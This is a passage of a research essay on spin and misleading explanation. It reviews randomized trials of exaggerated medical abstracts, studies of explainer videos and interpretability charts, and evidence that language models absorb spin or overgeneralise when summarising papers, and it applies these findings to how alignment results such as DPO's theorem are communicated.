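If researchers need more explanation, dramatic framing may be the wrong way to give it. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 randomly selected authors from machine learning conferences rate eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. Jacob Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI" came first, while Cotra's essay and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk came last. Common complaints were that the material was too philosophical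 or speculative, dwelt on fears, or lacked empirical evidence.

This was a pilot study, and its ranking is rough. The same people read everything in the same order and could see who wrote it. Gates and Burns didn't test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce, and one of the eight items was a talk by Gates.

Readers of the results raised a more basic objection. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, so researchers may have liked them because they contain little to dispute. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish the posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real area of research. Gates and Burns's ratings can't settle this because they measure only how researchers reacted to the explanations, not what they learned.

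### Sceptical slogans

Warnings about hype can themselves become slogans. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) describes how researchers in natural language processing, which builds systems that handle human language, had made the best models of the time sound less capable than they were. Bowman calls this underclaiming.

One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang automatically altered a reading test in ways that fooled many leading systems but not people. The best system they tested scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the altered one. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the altered test. In 2020, a prominent paper by Linzen still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". The result was sound, but the paper left out when it was obtained and which model it came from.

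A more philosophical claim lost its conditions in a similar way. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" refers to a relation between language and the outside world. On that definition, a translation program could work superbly without access to meaning, so the argument gives no basis for predicting how well the program translates. But other researchers cited it as though it showed a flaw in how particular models perform. Two of them used it to motivate a new training method, although their method also trained the model on form alone.

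Test design can create a false impression of weakness too. Researchers sometimes build a test entirely from questions that a chosen model gets wrong, so that model scores zero and similar models also do badly. Even a careful person could score zero on a test made up only of questions where they disagree with the majority, since many such disagreements are matters of judgement. These tests can help researchers find weaknesses, but Bowman considers the raw scores meaningless as measures of ability.

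Bowman's main worry is credibility. Suppose a company can see that its system for screening job applications works for its purposes. A researcher who says the system understands nothing will sound wrong, and the company may then ignore the same researcher's accurate warning that the system discriminates. Bowman also argues that people who underrate existing systems will prepare badly for more capable ones.

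Bowman predicts these harms through reasoning and does not cite cases of companies that stopped listening. The examples come from papers and include no evidence from readers, which is also missing from the case against positive slogans. Bowman does warn that overclaiming can encourage the reckless use of AI where mistakes do serious harm, and criticises a well-known claim that machine translation had reached human parity.

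Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test's designers set out to trick it or a model like it. Bowman asks this only of failures because researchers tend to repeat successes, but not failures, with each new generation of models. People can therefore keep repeating a claim that a technique fails long after the model tested is obsolete. The same three details would help a reader judge a report that alignment training failed to remove some behaviour from a model.

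## Does exaggerated wording change what professional readers believe?

Medical researchers have run a kind of experiment that the dispute over slogans in AI lacks. They prepare two versions of a clinical trial abstract, one with spin and one without, and randomly assign health professionals to read one or the other. Everyone then answers the same questions about the treatment. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers must come from the abstracts.

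These experiments focus on abstracts because busy readers depend on them. *A Brief Overview of Spin*, from metaresearch.nl, cites a 2024 study in which 98.6% of health academics and researchers read the abstract first.

### How an accurate abstract can mislead

A clinical trial usually has a primary outcome, the measurement the researchers chose in advance as the main test of the treatment. If chance could easily explain the difference in that outcome between the treated and untreated groups, the result is not statistically significant and the trial hasn't shown that the treatment works. The researchers can still write an abstract that makes the treatment look good using only accurate numbers.

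Boutron's lecture slides *Distorsion des résultats de la recherche clinique* (2024) include an example about psychotherapy for heavy drinkers. The 286 people in the programme cut their average from 6.17 drinks a day to 4.16 within a year, while another 286 who received no treatment went from 6.42 to 4.28. The adjusted difference between the groups was only 0.12 drinks, and if the therapy did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large 81% of the time. A reader who saw only the treated group's figures would probably credit the therapy for the drop.

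Researchers can also test many outcomes and report the ones that succeed. By convention, a single test of a useless treatment has a 5% chance of looking significant. With k independent tests,

chance of at least one false success = 1 − 0.95^k

Five tests give a 23% chance, and 52 tests give a 93% chance.

### SPIIN

Isabelle Boutron, an epidemiologist in Paris, led the first of these trials, SPIIN, published in 2014. According to the review *Misrepresentation and Distortion of Research in Biomedical Literature*, the team chose 30 published reports of cancer trials whose primary outcome was not significant but whose abstracts had spin in the conclusion. They rewrote each abstract to remove the spin, then gave 150 clinicians an original abstract and another 150 a rewritten one. These clinicians were authors of trial reports, trial investigators and reviewers of French research grants, so they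 should have been hard to fool.

For the main question, readers rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the average rating was 3.6 among readers of the spun abstracts and 2.9 among the others, a difference of 0.71 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the real effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

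Readers of the spun abstracts still mostly doubted the treatment, but spin made them somewhat less doubtful. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a spun abstract would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a clean one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect.

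The same readers rated the spun trials as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), so they seem to have noticed a problem, but they still rated the treatments as more promising. They were also more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3). Reading it might have corrected their first impression, but SPIIN measured only the response to the abstract.

*‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin, and SPIIN was still the only randomized trial of spin's effects among them.

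### Trials that changed less of the abstract

SPIIN changed every part of the abstract, so it couldn't show how much of the effect came from an exaggerated conclusion. Shinohara and a team in Japan (2017) tested the conclusion separately in a trial called DOCTOR, short for "Do Overstated Conclusions Trick Our Readers?". They took five published abstracts on psychiatric and related conditions and wrote a sober conclusion for each. The rest of the abstract was the same in both versions. Where an original had left out the primary outcome or its result, the team added it to both versions.

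The analysis covered 567 primary care physicians. Those who read an overstated conclusion rated the treatment's benefit at 4.10 out of 10 on average, and the others rated it at 4.18. The difference of 0.07 had a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.42, so if overstatement raised the ratings at all, it probably raised them by less than 0.3 points. However, the physicians rated the overstated conclusions as less valid, at 3.88 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the sober ones. More than 60% reported relying mainly on the results section, and about 15% on the conclusion.

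Some of the overstatements in the DOCTOR trial were mild. One original conclusion reported "strong evidence" that the treatment did not relieve hot flushes, then added that it might slightly improve sleep and mood. Another said that a therapy had improved some measures of work but not the symptoms of depression. Both stated the failure openly, so readers could hardly miss it. The trial is therefore better evidence about conclusions that emphasise a side benefit than about those that hide a failure.

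The wording of a title had even less effect in a trial by Wager and colleagues. At lectures in Britain and Croatia, 144 doctors and students read two abstracts about an imaginary painkiller. Everyone read the same first abstract, which described ten patients with no comparison group, so that the analysis could adjust for how harshly each person judged. The second described a placebo-controlled trial, and its title either stated the finding or only named the topic. Readers marked their confidence in the drug on a 100-millimetre line. After adjustment for ratings of the first abstract, confidence was 2.4 millimetres lower among readers whose title stated the finding, with a confidence interval from 8.5 lower to 3.6 higher.

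A large boost from the title therefore looks unlikely in that setting. But readers were at a lecture on judging evidence, with the abstract directly below the title, and the title repeated a finding from the abstract. The trial doesn't test what happens when a title exaggerates, or when someone remembers the title and never reads the abstract.

Only a very small study has tested whether promotional adjectives change readers' judgments. In *Impact of hype on clinicians' evaluation of trials* (Millar and Budgell, 2023), 12 chiropractors each read four abstracts, two of them with six added words or phrases such as "carefully designed" and "convincing evidence". The additions made no significant difference to how likely the readers were to use the treatment, or to their ratings of rigour, novelty and competence. The novelty ratings came closest to a significant difference, at 6.46 out of 10 with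 the hype and 5.50 without. Millar and Budgell estimate that they would need about 45 participants to detect an effect of that size, so their result is only weak evidence that hype has no effect.

### Trials with heavier spin

A trial with 128 physiotherapists in India found a larger effect than SPIIN did. The researchers took a published abstract with a high level of spin and rewrote it. *Effect of spin in the abstract of a randomised controlled trial* reports that readers of the original rated the treatment's benefit at 6.14 out of 10 on average, while readers of the rewritten version rated it at 4.3. Spin thus moved the average from below the midpoint of the scale to above it, a difference of 1.8 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 2.8).

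Khanpara and Prakash, in *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, suggest that clinicians may be too optimistic about new therapies or uncomfortable with numbers. Their trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Everyone read a version of the same abstract, so the trial also can't show whether other abstracts would have had such a large effect.

Spin may also influence patients and carers. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, 900 participants from these groups read news stories about drug studies. Those who read stories with spin thought the treatments were more likely to help than those who read stories without it did.

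### Does seeing the result protect readers?

Professionals may correct an exaggerated claim when they can see the result that conflicts with it, which would reconcile SPIIN with DOCTOR. DOCTOR's abstracts always gave the primary result, but SPIIN's spun abstracts often left out information. The ASCO Post's examples include abstracts that didn't identify the primary outcome or reported its result incompletely. SPIIN therefore tested more than wording, because some readers of the clean versions had facts that readers of the spun versions lacked.

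The two trials' results are also closer than their headlines suggest. SPIIN's estimate is 0.78 points higher than DOCTOR's, with a margin of error of about 0.73 points either way, so chance could nearly account for the gap. The trials also used different readers, experienced researchers in SPIIN and mainly practising physicians in DOCTOR.

A later experiment counts against the simple version of this explanation. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, invented a trial of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil. They wrote four abstracts, all reporting that Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil on a 24-point scale. The result was just statistically significant in two abstracts (p = 0.04) and just missed significance in the other two (p = 0.06). One abstract in each pair had spin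 in the title, results and conclusion.

The 297 people who completed the study, 81% of them students, rated their agreement that Naranex was better from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For the non-significant result, the median rating was 1 without spin and 6 with it, even though the spun abstract reported both the p-value of 0.06 and a confidence interval that included zero.

The abstract without spin may have misled people too. It reported "no statistically significant difference", and most readers firmly rejected the idea that Naranex was better. But the data slightly favoured Naranex, so an answer nearer the neutral 4 would have been more reasonable. When the p-value was 0.04, the median answer without spin was 7, although the estimated benefit was the same. Readers seem to have followed the stated conclusion in each abstract and paid little attention to the size or uncertainty of the effect.

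The experiments line up roughly by how much of the abstract the researchers changed:

| Trial | Difference between the versions | Effect of the stronger wording on belief in the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Jankowski and colleagues, non-significant result | Title, results and conclusion | Median up from 1 to 6 on a 7-point scale |
| Physiotherapists in India | Heavy spin in one abstract | Up 1.8 points out of 10 |
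| SPIIN | Spin of several kinds, including omissions | Up 0.71 points out of 10 |
| DOCTOR | Conclusion only | No clear change |
| Wager and colleagues | Title only | No clear change |
| Millar and Budgell | Six added words or phrases | No clear change, with only 12 readers |

A better explanation may be that readers correct a claim when the abstract contradicts it in plain words. In the example that Shinohara prints, the results section states that the groups "were not significantly different", so a reader could check the claim against that sentence. The spun Naranex abstract had no such sentence, so a reader had to know what a p-value of 0.06 implied. If this is right, a sentence saying that the theorem depends on the reference policy would do more to keep readers of the DPO paper from being misled than a formula that contains the policy.

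Nobody can confirm this from the existing trials, because they differ in too many other ways. The spun Naranex abstract also included favorable results for women and for patients who took their medication as directed, which the plain version left out. A direct test would give all readers the same spun abstract, add the words "no statistically significant difference" for half of them, and compare the two groups' answers.

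### Experienced researchers are more suspicious

The DOCTOR team reanalysed its data to find out which physicians had judged the conclusions well, and reported the results in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019). A good judgement meant rating an overstated conclusion below 5 for validity, or one that was not overstated at 5 or above.

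After allowing for other characteristics, physicians who had led clinical research had 2.97 times the odds of other physicians of judging the overstated conclusions well (odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). They did worse on the sober conclusions, where their odds were 0.58 times those of other physicians.

Physicians with research experience were harsher on both kinds of conclusion. They gave a low rating to 67% of the overstated conclusions and 50% of the sober ones, compared with 49% and 40% for the other physicians. They may also have been better at telling the two kinds apart, since their ratings differed by 17 percentage points and the other physicians' by 9, but in groups of this size that 8-point difference could easily be chance.

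Physicians' odds of spotting an overstatement were about a third lower for each additional decade since graduation (odds ratio 0.67), but experience made no clear difference on abstracts without overstatements. Tsujimoto and colleagues write in one passage of their discussion that physicians with longer careers judged more properly, but their tables and conclusion both show that those physicians did worse. The researchers suggest that younger doctors benefited from a reform of Japanese medical education in the 2000s that made evidence-based medicine compulsory. However, attending a workshop on the subject had no clear association with better judgement.

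These are associations from an exploratory analysis, and only 11% of the invited physicians visited the trial's website. Leading research might make people sceptical, or sceptical people might choose research. Either way, the result complicates the claim that experts see through exaggeration, because an expert who distrusts every abstract will reject the bad ones without working out what is wrong with them, and will also reject some good ones.

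Peer reviewers often miss spin. Boutron cites a 2016 study in which 76% of reviewers failed to identify it in the conclusions of abstracts. Of the 128 abstracts, 28 had no spin in the conclusion before peer review and 26 had none afterwards. The number with a high level of spin fell only from 66 to 61. These figures are evidence of how well peer review catches spin, but they don't show whether reviewers believed it, since a reviewer may disbelieve a sentence without objecting to it.

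### How common spin is

In the reports that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, the median share of trial abstracts with spin was 57%, but individual estimates ranged from about 10% to 84%. The estimates depend heavily on which papers the investigators choose and what they count. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, which covered 93 trials with non-significant primary outcomes, 48% of abstract conclusions had spin but only 11% of titles did.

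In *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026) checked 160 abstracts for seven faults and counted any abstract with at least one towards the 97%. The most common fault, in 90% of abstracts, was not mentioning adverse events. That is a real omission, but it is different from calling a failed treatment effective, which 77% of abstracts did in some form.

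Exaggerated wording is also common in machine learning papers, at least in medicine. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, examined 62 studies that used machine learning to predict outcomes such as cancer survival. They searched for words such as "novel", "excellent" and "perfect", checked each in context, and judged at least one too strong or leading in 35 studies (56%). Of the 36 studies that developed several models and could have compared them in the discussion, 32 did so, but none of the 32 had stated such a comparison as an aim or calculated how much data it would need. The randomized trials suggest that an occasional exaggerated word may influence readers less than the omission of a result.

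### When researchers repeat a claim without its conditions

A letter about opioids is the best-known medical example of a finding that people came to cite without its conditions. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published the one-paragraph letter, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had checked the records of 11,882 hospital patients who received at least one narcotic, and found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. They didn't follow people who took opioids at home for months to treat chronic pain.

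In 2017 Leung and colleagues found 608 later publications that cited the letter. About 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and about 81% didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. The letter's title also leaves out the hospital setting, but the text is only a few sentences long, so anyone who looked it up could have found that detail within a minute.

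Leung and colleagues believed that this citation pattern had contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about prescribing. Their count shows that authors repeated the claim too broadly, but not what individual doctors believed because of it or how many prescriptions they would have written otherwise. Drug companies were promoting opioids over the same period, so the letter's influence is hard to isolate.

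Researchers who study spin have made the same kind of mistake when describing SPIIN. Tier and colleagues write that clinicians rated the methods of the spun trials as more rigorous, but the clinicians actually rated them as less rigorous. *Evaluation of "Spin" in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports*, a paper about cardiology, describes SPIIN's readers as having "concluded that the drug was more effective". Both groups were doubtful, though to different degrees, and gave average ratings below 4 out of 10. The ASCO Post reports the numbers correctly but reverses the procedure by describing the spun abstracts as the rewritten ones.

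The first two errors make SPIIN's result tidier, because the lower ratings for rigour don't fit the simple lesson that spin improves every impression. Someone could make these errors without ill will, by remembering that spin makes research look better and filling in the detail about rigour from that general idea. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but the corrected figures were available to everyone who repeated the story.

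### Applying the trials to machine learning

All the readers in these trials were health professionals, health students, patients or carers. The studies of AI researchers by Field and by Gates and Burns didn't give comparable groups the same technical finding in stronger and weaker words.

The medical trials make it hard to argue that professional training is enough protection against spin. SPIIN's readers ran and reviewed clinical trials, and spin still shifted their ratings. The trials also suggest checking machine learning abstracts for omissions. The DPO abstract leaves out the theorem's assumptions, so it resembles SPIIN's incomplete abstracts more than DOCTOR's complete ones. Someone who reads only the abstract won't see anything that conflicts with its claims.

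The size of the effects doesn't transfer so easily. Clinicians rated how likely a treatment was to help, which is a matter of degree, whereas a belief about a guarantee is often either right or wrong. An example is the belief that DPO's theorem covers a reference policy that assigns some answers zero probability. Machine learning researchers can also check some claims by working through a derivation or running code, while a doctor can't repeat a cancer trial. But a doctor can compare an abstract with the trial's preregistered primary outcome. None of the 62 prediction studies that Dhiman and colleagues examined referred to an available protocol, so their readers had no such record of the original plan.

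Researchers could adapt the method fairly easily. One group would read the DPO abstract as published, and another would read it with an added sentence stating the theorem's conditions. Both groups would then say what DPO guarantees in several cases, including some where the conditions don't hold. A third group could see only the title, since many people encounter slogans that way and none of the medical trials with professionals tested the effect of reading a title alone.

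Recruiting enough people would be harder. Shinohara calculated that a two-group trial needs 506 readers to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect about as large as SPIIN's. If 10% of those invited responded, as in Field's survey, even a two-group trial would require about 5,000 invitations.

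## Do explainers leave people believing they understand more than they do?

An explainer can give people false beliefs about a technique, and it can also leave them thinking they understand the technique when they don't. Education researchers call the second problem an illusion of understanding. It could matter for alignment because someone who feels sure of a theorem has little reason to look up its conditions. The most direct experiments use school physics, while studies of machine learning practitioners have mostly tested charts that explain a model's predictions.

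### Two physics videos

In everyday speech, a moving object "has force" and stops when the force runs out. In physics, a force changes how an object moves, and an object with no overall force on it keeps going at the same speed. For *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) made a video about each idea. Both videos lasted just over two minutes and had the same drawings, narrator and main example, a golf ball that rolls to a stop. The narrator explained in the correct video that friction stops the ball, but said in the misleading one that the ball had used up its stored force.

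The researchers randomly assigned 149 first-year students to the videos; 80 watched the correct one and 69 watched the misleading one. The students were training to teach in primary schools, and 115 had taken no physics in their last three years of school. After the video, they rated ten statements covering four beliefs: that the video was correct, that it was easy to follow, that they now understood force, and that they needed no more teaching about it. They also took a test before and after the video. Some of the answers on the test fitted the physics and others fitted the misconceptions.

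| Measure | Misleading video | Correct video | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of understanding (1 is strongest, 5 is weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 | 0.002 |
| Misconception score, before and after | 34%, then 65% | 33%, then 35% | 0.477 |
| Correct physics score, before and after | 48%, then 50% | 45%, then 63% | 0.208 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation among students that is associated with which video they watched, after adjusting for their earlier test scores. The video accounted for almost half of the variation in misconceptions but almost none of the variation in confidence.

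Students felt they understood equally well after either video, so their confidence didn't show whether they had learned correct physics or a mistake. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had predicted that the misleading video would make students more confident, because its account fits everyday experience. The students who watched the correct video may have been overconfident too, since they scored only 63% on a test that the researchers had matched to the video.

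Popularity may be no better a guide. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer describe a German YouTube video in which the presenter says a car "has got a lot of force". By June 2021 it had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes, and one commenter preferred it to their teacher's explanation.

Nearly all the students were novices, and watching the videos as part of a university study may have made them more trusting. A machine learning researcher watching a video about a new training method knows far more about the surrounding subject and might catch an outright error. Omissions, which the physics experiment didn't test, could be harder to catch. Most inadequate explainers of DPO leave out a condition, and a missing condition doesn't contradict anything the viewer already knows.

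### Video or text

An experiment with the correct physics video gave little support to the idea that video itself causes the illusion because moving pictures make a subject feel easy. 78 students watched the video, and 72 read its script, laid out like a textbook page with two pictures. The two groups learned about the same amount, but the readers were slightly more confident that they understood (partial η² 0.043). The more confident students did not score noticeably higher in either group. The readers may have been more confident because a textbook page looks more authoritative than an online video.

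In *Does watching an explainer video help learning with subsequent text?* (2024), Krebs, Braschoß and Eitel gave 133 teaching and psychology students either an explainer video or its script, and then a longer text on the same subject. As expected, the video made the content seem more interesting and less difficult. But its viewers tended to underestimate how much they knew, which is another result that doesn't fit the usual worry that explainers make people overconfident.

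Half of the students also answered questions about the material before moving on to the text. The questions improved learning for those who had watched the video and impaired it for those who had read the script. Krebs and colleagues ran the study online and say it needs repeating under more controlled conditions. For now, it is a reason to doubt that explainer videos always inflate confidence or that quiz questions always help.

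### A task after the video

If only watching makes people overconfident, having them use the material might correct that. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments with trainee primary teachers, using a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy.

In the first experiment, 88 students had 30 minutes after the video to apply its ideas to new cases, such as a car driving uphill with friction, while another 96 did no task. On a five-point scale, where 5 now meant the strongest belief that they understood, the task group's average fell from 3.60 to 3.30 (d = 0.69, a medium-sized effect). But the task group didn't learn more, scoring 49% on the knowledge test compared with 50% for the students without a task.

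The fall in confidence was an improvement only if the students had been too confident to begin with. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer argue that they had been, because the students' test scores were low. But an average confidence rating of 3.60 is only a little above neutral, and no formula shows what test score would justify it. A better sign is whether the students who feel they understand are the ones who do. The correlation between confidence and knowledge was higher in the task group (0.36) than in the other group (0.21), which is a difference in the right direction, but chance could easily produce it in groups of this size.

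For the rating after the task, the researchers also dropped the statements about how easy the explanation was to follow, so part of the fall could come from the different questions. Their second experiment partly avoids this problem. 30 students did the same kind of task, 36 did an easier one that only required repeating the video's points, and 35 did none. Both task groups answered the same questions afterwards, and the students with the harder task ended up less confident, at 3.21 against 3.53. Having to apply an idea therefore seems to lower people's confidence more than having to repeat it.

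The longer-term results are much weaker. About a month later, only 48 of the 101 students took the follow-up test. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer conclude that those without a task had kept their illusion, because their confidence was unrelated to their scores (r = 0.03), while the correlation among students who had done a task was 0.50. But the students without a task now rated their understanding at only 2.49, below the neutral point, so most of them can't have had much of an illusion left. They had also known less to begin with, scoring 29% on the first test, compared with 41% and 44% in the other groups. The paper's discussion wrongly describes them as the group with more prior knowledge.

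In the first experiment, the students with the lowest test scores appeared to overestimate themselves most. Some of this pattern would occur even if everyone judged themselves equally well. The test was only moderately reliable, so the lowest scorers included people who had been unlucky on the day, and their confidence would look too high for their scores.

### What practitioners saw in the charts

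In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested two interpretability tools with people who already worked with machine learning. Both tools chart how much each input, such as a person's age or education, contributes to a model's predictions. One tool used a model simple enough to chart directly. The other, SHAP, divided the credit for each of a more complex model's predictions among the inputs. Every participant received a tutorial on the charts.

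The researchers first watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at exactly 38. Only four of the 11 showed any suspicion. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

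Kaur and colleagues then asked 197 practitioners in a survey what the axes of the charts meant. One axis on each chart showed a score for how much an input had contributed. For charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6% of participants described this axis accurately, and for the other two kinds of chart only 1.9% did. About half didn't understand it at all. They often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group.

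The researchers showed about half of the survey participants charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion or to call the model unready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it. One person who had seen the rearranged charts put together a story about education, marriage and full-time work, and concluded that the model's prediction made sense.

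People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, trusted the model less and were less willing to deploy it. These findings were exploratory, and there were exceptions. One participant with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

The survey also suggests that participants' confidence was partly justified. People who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to answer more of the factual questions about them correctly (r = 0.49), although participants overestimated how well they could explain the scores. Because everyone received a tutorial, we can't tell from this study whether the tutorials improved participants' understanding, worsened it or had no effect.

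Some data scientists relied on a tool's reputation where they didn't fully understand it. One who hadn't fully grasped the SHAP scores reasoned that the tool was popular and that its makers must have had a reason for showing them. Another said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". A researcher could easily reason the same way about a well-known alignment technique.

### Quicker and less accurate

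In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024, *Interpretability Gone Bad*) gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar income model. Twenty-five of the practitioners had no interpretability charts to begin with and worked with ordinary code, while the rest each had one of four interpretability tools.

The practitioners without a tool took about 20 minutes on average and got 59% of the answers right. Those with tools took three to five minutes and got 41% to 44% right, hardly better than the 40% expected from random guessing, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools would encourage careful thought, but these took more effort than static charts and did not improve accuracy.

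The questions were designed to be hard for chart users, since one wrong option always matched whatever looked most obvious in the chart. The people without tools also worked far longer, read more documentation and wrote more of their own code, so the slow work may have helped them more than the absence of charts did. That distinction makes little difference to someone deciding whether to rely on an explainer, because much of an explainer's appeal is that it saves time.

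The people without tools were also less confident in their answers, although they got more of them right. Prior experience with machine learning didn't protect the tool users in this experiment, which conflicts with the 2020 survey. Both findings about experience are exploratory, so it's still unclear whether experience helps.

More recent work uses language models to explain such charts in words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), these explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26 points. The people who knew least about such charts gained most. The higher ratings could reflect either better understanding or a stronger illusion of it.

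*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares such feelings with performance. Participants judged whether a model's answers were correct and rated how well various explanations helped them see how the model had reached each answer. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that a separate process produced after the model had answered. But the explanations they rated higher did not make them correspondingly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

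### How the mice disappear

News stories about Alzheimer's research can be used to measure how often a caveat is lost between a paper and the account most people see. Mice don't develop Alzheimer's disease naturally, so readers need to know when a result comes from mice. *What’s not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?* covers 623 papers from 2018 and 2019 on research with mice, 218 of which didn't mention mice in their titles. Headlines mentioned mice, or used an equivalent word such as "rodents" or "animal", 46.2% of the time when the paper's title did and 10.4% of the time when it didn't.

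Most of this gap arose because many headlines repeated a paper's title word for word. Nearly all of these copies were on ALZFORUM, a website that lists new papers by title. Without them, the figures were 19.9% and 13.6%, a much smaller but still statistically significant difference. Writers who composed their own headlines left out mice four times out of five, even when the paper's title mentioned them.

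Putting a condition in the title therefore helps mainly when people repeat the title, as lecturers do when they put DPO's subtitle on a slide. It does less to persuade writers to include the condition when they describe the work in their own words. Researchers also have an incentive to leave the condition out. Papers that omitted mice from their titles received an average of 18.8 tweets, compared with 9.7 for papers that mentioned them, and more news stories. The omission may not have caused the extra attention, because the papers may have differed in other ways. For instance, a more striking result might lead to both a bolder title and more attention.

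### Language models as explainers

Many people now ask a language model to explain papers, so it matters whether the model restores the missing conditions or drops more. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 language models the pairs of abstracts from SPIIN and asked them to rate the treatments as the clinicians had. Spin raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points out of 10, and the clinicians' by 0.71.

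The models could often recognise spin when the researchers asked about it directly. They classified 67% of the abstracts correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 97%. But even the models that identified spin well gave higher ratings to abstracts that contained it. When Yun and colleagues asked a model to decide whether an abstract had spin before rating the treatment, the average gap in ratings fell to 1.14 points.

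They repeated the test with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research and found a smaller gap of 1.99 points. GPT-4o had written the versions without spin for this set, and it may have removed less spin than the human editors did. Telling the models which abstracts had spin cut the gap to 1.05 points, but giving them their own guesses about which ones had it made no difference.

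Spin also carried over into summaries. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the cancer abstracts for a reader about ten years old. Three of the models, given only these summaries, rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. The study did not test the summaries on people. The three raters came from the same group of easily swayed models, so human readers might respond less strongly.

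Models also broaden claims that had no spin. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: a statement about particular people becoming one about a whole category, the past tense becoming the present, and a description becoming a recommendation. For example, "The drug helped 60% of the participants" might become "the drug helps patients".

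Of 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already made at least one broad claim of this sort. The models' summaries of the same abstracts usually contained more, and asking for accuracy often made matters worse:

| Model | Summaries with a broad claim, simple request | Summaries with a broad claim, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
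| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a doctors' digest. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this in their abstract as "nearly five times more likely", but odds and likelihood are different. If 30 in 100 expert summaries had a broad claim, 4.85 times the odds would mean about 68 in 100 model summaries did, a little over twice as many.

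Some of the changes the researchers counted are slight, such as "reduced" becoming "reduces", which may not affect the conclusion a reader draws. The researchers also didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. The change from particular people to a whole category is more serious and was also the most common. A similar change in a summary of an alignment paper would turn a result for the models in the experiment into a claim about language models in general.

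The models tested by Yun and by Peters and Chin-Yee date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The exact percentages are probably out of date, but it is hard to guess whether they would now be higher or lower. Among the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested, newer ones tended to generalise more than older ones, but the Claude models consistently stayed close to the original texts.

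A language model's account of a paper can also depend on which part it reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section. The test covered only one model and a small set of journals from one publisher, but a researcher who wants a summary that keeps the conditions on a paper's findings still has reason to give the model the full text.

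## What DPO's title says and what its theorem proves

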